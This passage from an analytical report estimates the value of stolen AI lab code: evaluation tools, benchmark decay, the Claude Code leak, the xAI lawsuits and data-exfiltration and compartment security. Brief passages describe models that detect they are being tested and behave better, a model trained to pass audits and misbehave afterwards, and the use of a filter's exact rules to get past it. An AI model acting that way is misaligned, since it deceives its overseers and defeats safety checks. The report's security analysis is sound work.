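Inspect is one of several free evaluation tools. Another, lm-evaluation-harness, runs academic benchmarks. Harbor is newer and comes from the team that made Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Merrill and Shaw (2025) say in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that virtually every frontier lab had used the first version of that test. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion to Petri that measures one behaviour in depth.

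| Tool | Developer | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI and Meridian Labs | General testing, with over 200 ready-made evaluations |
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI | Academic benchmarks |
| Harbor | Terminal-Bench team | Testing agents in many cloud containers at once, and collecting attempts for reinforcement learning |
| Petri | Anthropic, now Meridian Labs | Broad search for bad behaviour |
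| Bloom | Anthropic | Measuring how often one behaviour occurs |

A lab's internal runner may still be better at very large scale. AISI points out that serious testing also needs a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to models, and computing power to host the models. It says most teams build all this from scratch, but it has now published its own methods and some of the code. A lab's version would also be hard to move to another cluster, as a training framework would.

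The settings used with an evaluation runner can change a model's scores considerably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that new agent software, environments and token limits significantly improved models' results on that coding benchmark in February 2026. Epoch AI describes these settings publicly, so a thief has no reason to steal a lab's settings.

### Why Anthropic gave Petri away

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but it released the tool in October 2025 and transferred its development to a nonprofit the following May (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said that independence from any lab would help people see the results as neutral and credible. It also released Bloom so that researchers could measure a behaviour without first building the software themselves.

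This suggests that Anthropic expects to gain more from other people using these tools than from keeping them secret. But that reasoning applies mainly to safety tests, because a good honesty score persuades few people if only the developer can check it. A lab that uses tests to choose its training data doesn't need to persuade outsiders, so the releases are weak evidence about how labs value their development tests. Anthropic also kept some of its tooling private. Its *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a filter for unrealistic scenarios that is similar in design to one in the company's internal auditing tools.

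### How test sets wear out

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in public software projects, each with hidden tests that a correct fix should pass. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. It became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

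First, many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so even a perfect programmer who had never seen the hidden tests might score only about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%.

The second is that some of the answers were in the models' training data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark flawed.

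OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Keeping the tasks secret would not have prevented either problem, so a thief who takes a lab's private tests may find that many are faulty and that the rest become too easy for the thief's models within a year or so.

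Graders have similar weaknesses. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the original projects reviewed repairs that the automated grader had passed, and would have rejected many of them. When a model does the grading, the choice of model matters. Anthropic compared scores from 11 possible judges for Bloom with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86, and the worst had 0.23. Anthropic published the comparison, so a thief doesn't need to steal anything to learn which model to use.

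### Training on a rival's hidden tests

A thief who stole 500 hidden tasks would do better to measure its own models with them than to train on them. Training on them would produce a high score on a test that nobody outside the rival lab sees. It might also teach the thief's model something, but commissioning 500 similar tasks would cost only $100,000 to $1 million at the prices Barber and Denain report.

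The hidden tasks in a public benchmark are more tempting to a thief. SWE-Bench Pro's makers keep some of its 1,865 tasks private, according to the software company Tessl. A developer that trained on those tasks could publish an inflated score that customers might believe.

The owner of stolen evaluation tasks can lose more than the thief gains. If a rival steals the tasks and keeps them private, the owner mainly loses a fair comparison with that rival. If the tasks reach the public web, they can end up in the owner's training data, and rising scores may then reflect memorization. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can mislead research priorities and safety decisions. Replacing the tests may cost less than acting on misleading scores. If each expert review of the SWE-bench candidates took an hour and cost $100, the reviews cost about $510,000 in total. If a contaminated test led a lab to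 choose a dataset that was 5% less efficient, the lab would waste $10 million on a $200 million training run.

Newer methods reduce this loss. Bloom generates new scenarios from a short description of the behaviour each time it runs, and Anthropic developed the four evaluations it released with the tool in a few days. OpenAI used AI agents to look for faults in SWE-Bench Pro, and they flagged 200 broken tasks, compared with 249 found by human reviewers. As test sets become easier to write and check, stolen ones should lose value too.

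### Harm to other people

The marginal value of stolen code doesn't count harm to anyone except the owner. This makes little difference for most lab code, but tests for dangerous capabilities are an exception. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers need difficult questions and reliable answers to grade against. Multiple-choice questions on textbook biology would give a thief little that isn't in a library, but detailed expert solutions could be hazardous even if no rival lab would pay for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a related distinction between insights that deserve protection for their strategic importance and those that deserve it for their potential misuse.

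Stolen details of safety tests can also be dangerous. Many capable models detect when they are being tested and behave better, which makes them look safer than they are. Anthropic used more realistic scenarios and filtered out implausible ones, which reduced signs of this awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. A developer who knew the scenarios could train a model to recognise them, so that it passed an audit and misbehaved afterwards. The exact rules of a filter that blocks dangerous requests may be worth little to a competitor but a lot to someone who wants to get past it.

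There is a strong case, however, that sharing evaluation code makes AI safer. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and AISI made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Outsiders also find mistakes. METR could check the SWE-bench grader because it had Epoch AI's recorded attempts, and Terminal-Bench users found several faulty tasks, including one that broke whenever YouTube changed its anti-bot defences. A private test set probably has similar faults and fewer people looking for them.

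These benefits come mostly from sharing runners, graders and ordinary tasks, and they hardly require a lab to publish hazardous answers or the exact settings of its safeguards. Safety scenarios are harder to share because, although outsiders need to see them to judge a test's quality, published scenarios can end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic publishes Petri's scenarios and keeps adding more, including 70 in January 2026. A lab could also withhold some scenarios and compare a model's behaviour on the public and withheld sets, which would give it some warning if the model had learned to recognise the public ones.

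## What known thefts and leaks of AI code have yielded

AI code or know-how has been stolen or leaked in a few cases, which allow a partial check on estimates of its worth. The clearest case was an accidental leak, so nobody disputes what got out, and anyone could use it.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly included a debugging file in an update to Claude Code, its programming agent. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive of the tool's full source code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, puts the total at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed the leak, blamed human error in packaging the release, and said the leak had exposed no customer data or credentials. It did not expose the model weights either.

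The leaked code was an agent harness, which was not used to pretrain the model. The loop that gets the next action from the model and carries it out is engine code, while the prompts and the rules about which actions the model may take without approval are closer to a recipe.

Copies spread across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. According to heise's *Claude Code Leak*, Anthropic had thousands of repositories blocked and then quickly narrowed its demands to just under a hundred. Meanwhile, the developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to rewrite the core of the program in Python. The makers of this version, Claw Code, say it contains none of Anthropic's files, which makes it harder to remove on copyright grounds.

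The leak also gave competitors a list of unreleased features. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, found further signs of an unannounced model and expected it to come in a fast and a slow version. A rival could use such information for planning, but only until Anthropic released the products. Paz was more concerned that the code revealed how Anthropic's internal systems worked and could help someone get around its safeguards.

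### Did rivals copy the design?

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agent harnesses, including the leaked snapshot of Claude Code. It also compared April and July 2026 versions of eight of them. It found a good deal of imitation. Codex adopted the exact names of Claude Code's hooks (the points where users can attach their own commands) and added a way to import Claude Code sessions and settings. Another harness, OpenHands, can now read Claude Code's plugins.

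This is weak evidence that the leak helped rivals, because users already work with these names and file formats, and a competitor could copy most of them without seeing the source. Importing a customer's settings is also an obvious way to win that customer. The April versions came out after the leak, so the comparison has no baseline from before it. Anthropic had also published four articles on agent design between December 2024 and September 2025, and Barbaste and colleagues found that the articles' advice closely matched the harnesses of all four large developers in the study.

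A better test is whether rivals copied techniques that only the source code would reveal in detail. For each harness, Barbaste and colleagues list a signature, meaning something no other system in the study did in the same form as of July. Claude Code's signature includes loading tools only when the model needs them and letting a sub-agent reuse the part of the prompt the model has already processed. Three months after the leak, no other harness in the study had this exact combination, though Codex and a harness called Hermes also start sub-agents from a copy of the parent's context. Rivals may have had their own solutions that worked well enough.

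Companies that wanted a working harness in March 2026 also had plenty of free code to learn from. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all developed harnesses in the open, and Alibaba built its Qwen Code from Google's Gemini CLI. The leak added only whatever Claude Code did better than these public harnesses.

### A harness without its model

Barbaste and colleagues also collected the scores that four developers reported in spring 2026 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The sizes are approximate.

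| Harness | Lines of code | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 100 in the basic agent | 74% or more |
| OpenHands | 80,000–110,000 | 77.6% |
| Claude Code | 500,000 | 72.7% |
| Codex | 1.1 million | 69.1% |

The developers used different models at different times, so these scores cannot show which harness is best. But a 100-line program could hardly have come so close if the model needed a large harness to fix bugs. Most of the extra code in the commercial products handles safety, the user interface and connections to other software. A company selling an agent needs those things but can also get them from the open products.

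Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, keeping the model fixed while trying 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 tasks from the same benchmark. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, although they used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. With only 50 tasks, each one changes the score by two percentage points, so a small gain between two releases could easily go undetected, but a large, steady improvement over all 35 would have been hard to miss.

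Harnesses still make a difference. Epoch AI raised models' scores on this benchmark partly by changing the agent software. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system that started with a bare command line and used AI to improve its own harness, reaching 71.9%. The gains came from better tools, middleware and long-term memory, and they carried over to other families of models. Such improvements could be worth stealing if they were secret, but they won't stay secret for long if AI can find them automatically.

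A stolen harness also goes out of date quickly. The five open harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. A thief would have to maintain the stolen version alone, or it would fall behind the free ones.

The business around a harness can still be worth a great deal. In June 2026 SpaceX announced that it would buy the company behind Cursor, a popular coding agent, for $60 billion. That price includes customers, staff and a brand, which someone who copies the source code doesn't get. Someone who runs Claude Code's harness with another company's model also gets only that model's performance.

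The leak appears to have produced a popular rewrite and some product intelligence, but no obvious gain for any competitor. The harness probably added little to what a rival lab already had, since free alternatives did the same job and coding agents could cheaply rebuild whatever those lacked.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleges a theft of training code, which would be more informative. Xuechen Li joined the company in February 2024 as one of its first roughly 20 engineers and helped train its model, Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Li copied confidential files to a personal system on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. It also alleges that Li admitted this in a handwritten document with a lawyer present.

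That first complaint, filed in August, gave little detail about the files. By early September the allegation had grown to cover the "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). If that is accurate, Li had material from several of the codebases in this ranking, probably including some of the recipes.

The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted. Judge Rita Lin found enough evidence for a temporary order, which is not a final finding of theft. The FBI had already searched Li's home, car and hotel room, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of posts by the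 Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. Federal prosecutors told Li that he was the subject of a criminal investigation, and he invoked his right not to incriminate himself. News reports on the related OpenAI case in June 2026 mentioned neither a criminal charge against Li nor a judgment in xAI's civil suit against him.

xAI claimed that the files could save a competitor "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort". It did not show how it arrived at this, apart from noting that it had invested billions itself. OpenAI already had working versions of nearly everything, so it would probably have gained far less than xAI had spent.

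The claim could be true. To save $2 billion on a $10 billion training run, a recipe would have to be 1.25 times as compute-efficient as OpenAI's own methods. No recipe could save that much on a $1 billion run. For the claim to hold, xAI would have had to be clearly ahead of OpenAI in the methods that mattered, and Li's files would have had to contain the methods responsible for most of that lead.

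xAI's own history also makes the claim of an "insurmountable" advantage less convincing. The complaint says that xAI entered the market in November 2023 and had one of the world's most advanced models within two years. By this account, a new company with enough money and good engineers could build the whole stack in about two years. That is a long time to save for a developer starting from nothing, but OpenAI wasn't starting from nothing.

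### The suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of getting secrets through employees it had hired from xAI. According to Beck Reed Riden, an amended complaint listed the secrets as Grok's source code, its training and fine-tuning processes, the design of xAI's inference clusters, and methods for building data centres. In it, xAI also accused a second engineer of copying infrastructure code before moving to OpenAI, and claimed that OpenAI had used xAI's methods to make its own training more efficient.

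Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) quotes her ruling that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or that the former employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI. xAI's lawyers had argued that they could not get such evidence until the court let them examine OpenAI's records, but Lin did not accept this as a reason to let the suit continue. She also wrote that possessing a trade secret is not by itself misappropriation, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

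xAI tried again in March. The new complaint pointed to interviews in which OpenAI had asked Li about past projects, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin considered such questions a routine part of hiring. On 15 June she dismissed the case for good, and South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her view that it would be "futile" to continue.

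The rulings are almost no evidence of what the code was worth. OpenAI had withdrawn Li's job offer, so Li never started work there. Beck Reed Riden points out that the order keeping Li out of OpenAI also made it harder for xAI to argue that OpenAI had used the files. OpenAI says the second engineer deleted the copied material before joining. If both accounts are right, OpenAI could not have gained an advantage from the code, however good it was.

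OpenAI's withdrawal of the offer does show that stolen code can be a liability to a rival lab. Beck Reed Riden notes that a court could issue orders affecting the thief's main products, and that a person convicted of stealing trade secrets faces up to ten years in prison per count. If a stolen recipe would save a lab $35 million, as in the earlier example, but carries a 1% chance of a court order that costs the lab $5 billion in sales, the expected legal cost is $50 million. The lab would be better off without the recipe. A state-backed developer outside the court's reach would not face this cost.

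### Why it is hard to prove use

In older trade-secret cases, the stolen material often left visible traces in the thief's product. Beck Reed Riden describes one in which a company's design software had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's. In another, a court considered whether a start-up called AllRide had used the self-driving code of its competitor WeRide. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, whose code required that position.

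A language model rarely provides clues like these. The code that trained it is not part of the finished product, and customers see only the model's answers. Better data filtering, more chips or a method from a published paper can all make those answers better in general. Beck Reed Riden emphasizes that even the companies that build these models do not fully understand them.

The main obstacle, though, is probably getting access to the developer's own records. Even researchers who understood a model completely might find that its training used a particular learning rate without being able to tell whether the developer had stolen the number or found it by experiment. The useful evidence would be in records such as the developer's code history, its messages and the trials it ran before choosing the setting. An outsider can't see those without a court order, and under Lin's rulings a company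 needs specific facts to get one.

The likely size of the gain makes a theft even harder to detect from outside. If public methods improve threefold a year, a thief who stole something as useful as Beam's quality classifier would be only about 3.3 months ahead of schedule. Labs often release new models closer together than that, and outsiders don't know exactly what schedule a developer was on. A sudden improvement would also be less suspicious now than in the WeRide case, because coding agents let developers work much faster.

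Some stolen code would be easier to recognize. A rare bug in stolen engine code might cause the same failure in two companies' services, and a new model might share an unusual architecture with another lab's unreleased one. Recipes have the highest value for their size, but they are among the hardest assets to trace because a recipe can be a few numbers that another team could plausibly have chosen.

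### Google's chips and OpenAI's forum

A federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors had charged Ding in March 2024, as Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported. According to the US Justice Department, the stolen documents covered the design of Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. Ding copied them in 2022 and 2023 while founding an AI company in China.

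Most of this material falls under pretraining frameworks and inference stacks, but it also includes hardware designs, which fall under neither. Google's cluster software is built for its own TPU chips, so a Chinese developer with Nvidia or Huawei chips could have used the general design more easily than the code. A company designing its own chips might have gained more. No successful product based on the documents is publicly known, and the arrest came less than a year after the copying ended.

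Ding's conviction establishes that he stole real trade secrets, but the jury did not have to decide what the documents were worth to anyone who used them. According to Beck Reed Riden's list of what prosecutors must prove for theft of trade secrets, they must show that the defendant intended to use the information for someone else's benefit, but not that anyone actually benefited.

Two other incidents involved conversations more than code. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In October 2026 researchers at the security start-up Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems, and eSecurity Planet reported that they had reached internal messages. Anthropic said the intrusion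 exposed no source code or model weights and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

Neither statement rules out a loss of valuable know-how, since an explanation of why a training run failed might appear in a message but not in the code. There is no public sign that anyone gained from what the OpenAI hacker read. The Cathedral researchers were demonstrating a weakness, so nobody would expect their intrusion to lead to a better model.

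### A record with few useful cases

Only the Claude Code leak definitely gave working code to people who were free to use it. Li's files apparently never reached a team that could train a model with them, and an arrest interrupted whatever Ding was planning. The files that TeamPCP offered for sale may have been peripheral to Mistral's work. There is no documented case of a capable developer having another lab's pretraining framework, data pipelines or reinforcement-learning code for a year with results that outsiders could see.

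The cases that become public are also unusual. Accidental leaks are visible because anyone can download the leaked files, and insiders are easier to sue or prosecute because their names and employment histories are known. RAND considers insiders a serious threat too, but they probably account for a smaller share of all thefts than of the known cases. A state that copied a lab's experiment records without detection would have good reason to keep quiet, and its developers could present any resulting improvement as their own research.

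The short gap between closed and downloadable models also does not show whether stolen methods helped developers catch up, since it would look the same either way.

Many competitors had the agent harness code and months to use it, so the lack of visible gains is reasonable evidence against harnesses having a high value. It should hardly change the estimates for the other codebases, because a stolen data recipe could save its user $50 million without leaving any public trace.

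## Which code could be guarded like model weights

A lab can protect its weights with a defence that relies on little more than their size. It caps the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold them, so that even a thief who gets in needs a long time to copy them out. If a file has *S* bytes and the cap is *b* bits per second, copying it takes

t = 8S / b

seconds. At 10 megabits per second, one terabyte of weights takes about nine days, which gives the lab a fair chance of noticing, but 50 megabytes of code takes 40 seconds. The table applies the same cap to some assets from earlier sections. The Xiaomi figure assumes 110,000 tokens per attempt and four bytes per token.

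| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned web text for Olmo 3 | 36.5 terabytes | 11 months |
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 9 days |
| Transcripts from one step of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning | 11 gigabytes | 2.5 hours |
| Files that TeamPCP offered from Mistral | 5 gigabytes | 67 minutes |
| A codebase | 50 megabytes | 40 seconds |
| Dean's most useful 10 kilobytes | 10 kilobytes | Under a hundredth of a second |

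The lab would have to lower the cap to 500 bits, or about ten words of text, per second for the code to also take nine days to steal, and nobody could work under that limit. The higher cap of ten megabits per second is tolerable for weights because a model's answers are small. That rate can carry about 300,000 tokens per second.

Labs already use this defence. In May 2025 Anthropic listed limits on outgoing data among the measures it had introduced to protect weights from criminals and other non-state attackers. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic enforced these limits in its network as of February 2026, whereas RAND's level 4 calls for enforcing them in hardware. These limits would protect a processed dataset even better than they protect the weights, and would slow the theft of raw training transcripts. They would barely affect the theft of a recipe or a table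 showing which trials failed.

### Code that many people have to open

Weights are also easier to guard because few people need to handle the file. From WSL2 upwards, a lab keeps weights on servers and never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this rules out whole categories of attack. They doubt that a lab could ever isolate its insights as completely, because researchers have to read, change and discuss them every day.

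AI agents now need access to the code too. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. An agent can't write that code without reading the code around it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with broad access might reveal restricted material to an employee who isn't cleared for it. At ISL4 they would ban code assistants that run outside the lab's own systems. A frontier lab could comply by running its own models locally, but it would also have to limit each agent to the files that its user is allowed to see.

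### Dr. Chen and the training recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues return to their invented company, FrontierOrg, to show what stricter protection means in practice. Its training-process team has a recipe that saves a lot of computation. Dr. Chen, who works on data, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data so that her team can decide what to collect next.

| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | What a thief gets by taking over her account or her team's systems |
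|---|---|---|
| No compartments | The whole recipe, pasted into a shared chat channel | The whole recipe, which is also available from anyone else in the channel |
| ISL1 | Access to the training team's repository | The whole recipe, which is also available through any other employee's account |
| ISL2 | A summary from the team lead, who decides what she needs to know | The summary and her own team's work |
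| ISL3 | A cleaned-up summary, sent through a logged channel between two code-named compartments | The same, but unusual requests set off an alert |
| ISL4 | A summary that two people approve, marked so that a leaked copy leads back to her | The same, because the training team's files use separate encryption keys |
| ISL5 | A summary that two people carry over on physical media from a separate building | The same, and no network connection to the training team |

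Chen learns about the same amount from ISL2 upwards, but the higher levels make it harder for a thief to get from her summary to the recipe. At ISL2 the barrier is a manager's judgement and the company's habits. At ISL3 the computer systems enforce it, and at ISL4 even full control of her team's servers would not unlock the other compartment. At ISL5 Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and nobody in one of the most sensitive compartments can belong to another.

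The thief in this example starts outside the training-process team. A spy who recruited someone from that team would get the recipe at any level, though strict compartments would keep the recruit from also taking the data team's methods.

The example also assumes that Chen can do her job with only a summary. That may often be wrong, because choices in one part of development can depend on choices in another, as the removal and repetition of pages did in Olmo 3's data pipeline. A lab could reduce this problem by letting Chen submit a dataset to a small trial of the recipe and see only the scores. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a similar pilot for weights, in which even researchers would use models through an interface without direct access to the weights.

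The restrictions on staff tighten quickly with each level. ISL2 adds little beyond good practice, such as encrypted disks and proper exit procedures for people who leave. At ISL3, researchers can't use their own devices or removable drives, and the lab monitors their behaviour for signs of insider theft. At ISL4, the lab also restricts foreign travel, reviews publications and social media, requires staff to report relationships, and allows remote work only from approved places. ISL5 bans all remote work on insights and may require some people to live on site.

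The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed most about measures like these. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense, which depends on how valuable the insights are.

### WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for code

A lab might choose WSL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights partly because weights are easier to protect. Weights are stored on a limited number of systems, and a lab can restrict access to those without changing how everyone works. To protect insights to the same standard, it would have to restrict conversations and documents across its whole research staff.

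ISL2 does not cover insiders, so a lab at that level should not expect to stop an employee from doing what Linwei Ding did at Google.

ISL3 is designed to protect against insiders, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab could probably reach it while remaining a recognizable company. A lab with valuable recipes therefore seems better off combining WSL4 with ISL3 than with ISL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap* already puts frontier labs at roughly level 3, but it doesn't rate the security of code and weights separately.

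### Enclaves for weights

The SL5 Standard puts weights and most code in different zones. Thiergart and colleagues propose an SL5 Network with no connection to any outside network, including the internet. Staff would use it only in secure rooms, without wireless devices. The network would contain Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them, including those used for training, inference and fine-tuning. Each enclave would stay within one facility and run only code the lab has tested and signed. Hardware would limit the data leaving it, and staff would have to move anything larger on encrypted physical media.

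Research that doesn't need the weights happens in the wider SL5 Network, so most source code would be cut off from the internet but would not be behind the cap. The cap wouldn't protect code anyway, because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. They still give code a great deal of protection, since ISL4 also calls for isolated networks for sensitive research. But the two zones alone would not keep one research team's methods from another, whereas RAND's compartments would.

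Some of the data pipeline might end up inside an enclave for practical reasons. Suppose a lab used a protected model to rewrite web text on the scale of Nemotron-CC, which contains 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens. At four bytes per token, moving the rewritten text out at 10 megabits per second would take about 70 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, which would give the rewritten text the same protection as the weights.

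Serving code is the other natural candidate. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities where one-way data links and strict partitions protect algorithms and users' data as well as weights. The code that loads and moves weights already has to run beside them, and relatively few engineers should need to change it. The lab would also have to protect the copies those engineers work on, or a thief could take those instead.

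It is uncertain how soon a lab could work this way. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years (*Frontier Safety Roadmap*, 2026). By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. It had not given the same attention to physical security. Inference is probably easier to isolate than research because requests and answers are small and the inference program changes less often than experiments do.

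### What labs have promised

Labs' public security commitments are mostly about models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, at its higher capability thresholds, developers show that theft of model weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It says this would probably require security close to RAND's level 4. The policy also recommends internal compartments, but their purpose is to limit sabotage by AI systems and misuse by insiders. Anthropic does not promise to meet these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

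Anthropic's plans have sometimes gone further. Its non-binding security plans from October 2024, which it still publishes, include graded access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" and monitoring of access to "high value IP". In February 2026 it listed seven candidates for ambitious security research, including identifying its most valuable algorithmic secrets and finding a way to give them extra protection. It instead chose the isolated-network prototype and a method for checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This choice is only weak evidence that Anthropic considers its secrets unimportant, because an isolated network would protect code too.

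Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for threats. These records could expose an employee who was collecting recipes. But they might also put much of what a thief would want from experiment records in one place, so they would need strong protection.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also ties security to a model's capabilities, not to the value of the code. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes its requirement for additional safeguards during the development of any model that reaches, or is likely to reach, "Critical" capability, even if OpenAI never releases it. Code on the same systems would benefit too. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise bases its security recommendations on the risk of weight theft.

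These frameworks deal with catastrophic harm, and a stolen model can cause harm much sooner than a stolen recipe. Labs also have strong commercial reasons to guard trade secrets even without a public commitment. Anthropic, for example, redacts parts of its public roadmap partly to protect its intellectual property. The lack of a public commitment on code is therefore poor evidence of how well labs protect it, though it leaves outsiders with little basis for holding labs to account. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that labs should extend their inventories of internal models to include training data and proprietary algorithms, and then decide which of these need extra security.

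### The case for protecting selected files

A lab might get most of the benefit of strict security by applying it to a few files. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A small share of the files holds most of the value.
2. The lab can separate those files from the code that its staff and agents use every day.
3. Their contents would not soon reach rivals anyway, through departing staff or independent discovery.
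4. The protection prevents more loss than it causes by slowing research and discouraging publication.

There is fairly good evidence that value is concentrated, since short fixes such as Marin's QK-Norm and DAPO's adjustments made a large difference. But single choices mattered little in Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, so a lab would often need to protect a whole set of choices and the records behind it, which is still far smaller than a codebase. It is harder to know which set to protect. Anthropic's proposed project would have had to start by identifying the company's most valuable secrets, which suggests that Anthropic had no complete list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that guarding a few obvious "crown jewels" would be enough.

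Separating sensitive material from the rest of a shared repository is awkward but possible. One ISL3 measure is to combine sensitive material with the rest of a program only when a job runs. Engineers could then work on a shared training framework while its learning rates, reward rules and rewriting prompts stayed in a restricted store. The lab would also have to restrict logs and dashboards, or anyone could read the settings there. Separation works badly when the valuable part is a fast piece of engine code that many people have to maintain.

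Separating access to code and data can also hide mistakes. An engineer who could see only the code would have had a harder time finding the shuffling fault in Marin's run.

People are the biggest problem for short secrets. Suppose *n* people know a recipe, each has a chance *q* per year of passing it to a rival, and they act independently. The chance that it gets out within *t* years is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

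If *q* is an illustrative 1% and the recipe stays useful for 4.4 months, as in the earlier example, a group of 20 has about a 7% chance of losing it. For the roughly 1,000 people who Dean thought had broad access to a leading lab's secrets, the chance is about 98%. Encrypting the file would make almost no difference for the larger group. The lab would first have to reduce the number of people who know the recipe, and those who already know it would still know it.

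Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend exit procedures and a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, but their experts considered former employees a feasible source for every class of attacker. Very strict rules could increase this risk if they drove researchers to other labs.

Independent discovery further limits the benefit. A security system that took a year to build would have come too late to protect the recipe behind DeepSeek's R1, because DAPO appeared about two months after R1. A permanent compartment could protect each new recipe from the start, but for some recipes it would gain the lab only a few weeks.

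Detailed records of large training runs are much better suited to the protection given to model weights than a learning rate is, because they are hard to memorize and expensive to recreate, and few people need all of them. A library of unreleased RL tasks and graders has similar advantages, since the training system can use a task without every researcher reading it. A quality classifier is harder to memorize than a threshold, but an engineer who knew how the lab had built it could probably make another.

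Whether the protection is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it slows research. Suppose a lab's methods improve threefold a year and strict compartments slow that progress by 5%. After a year, the lab would need 3^0.05, or about 1.06, times as much computation for the same result, which would add $11 million to a $200 million run. If the compartments lowered the chance of losing the $35 million recipe from the earlier example by ten percentage points, they would reduce a thief's expected gain by $3.5 million, so on these figures the lab would be better off without them.

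If the compartments affected only a tenth of the research, the added cost would fall to about $1.1 million and the protection would be worthwhile. These figures are illustrative, and a lab's loss can be larger or smaller than a thief's gain. Larger training runs increase both the value of the recipe and the cost of slower research, so their size alone doesn't determine whether protection is worthwhile. By this calculation, strict protection is worthwhile only if a lab can confine it to a small part of its work.

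A lab that kept everything secret would also lose the benefits of publication, such as having outsiders work on its serving software and find faults in its tests. It could keep many of these benefits by protecting only selected material. For example, it could publish its engine code but restrict the records of its largest runs, much as Xiaomi released its framework but only some of its tasks. If the lab plans to publish a method with its next model, the method has to stay secret for only a few months, and sharing the details only with people who need them is probably enough.
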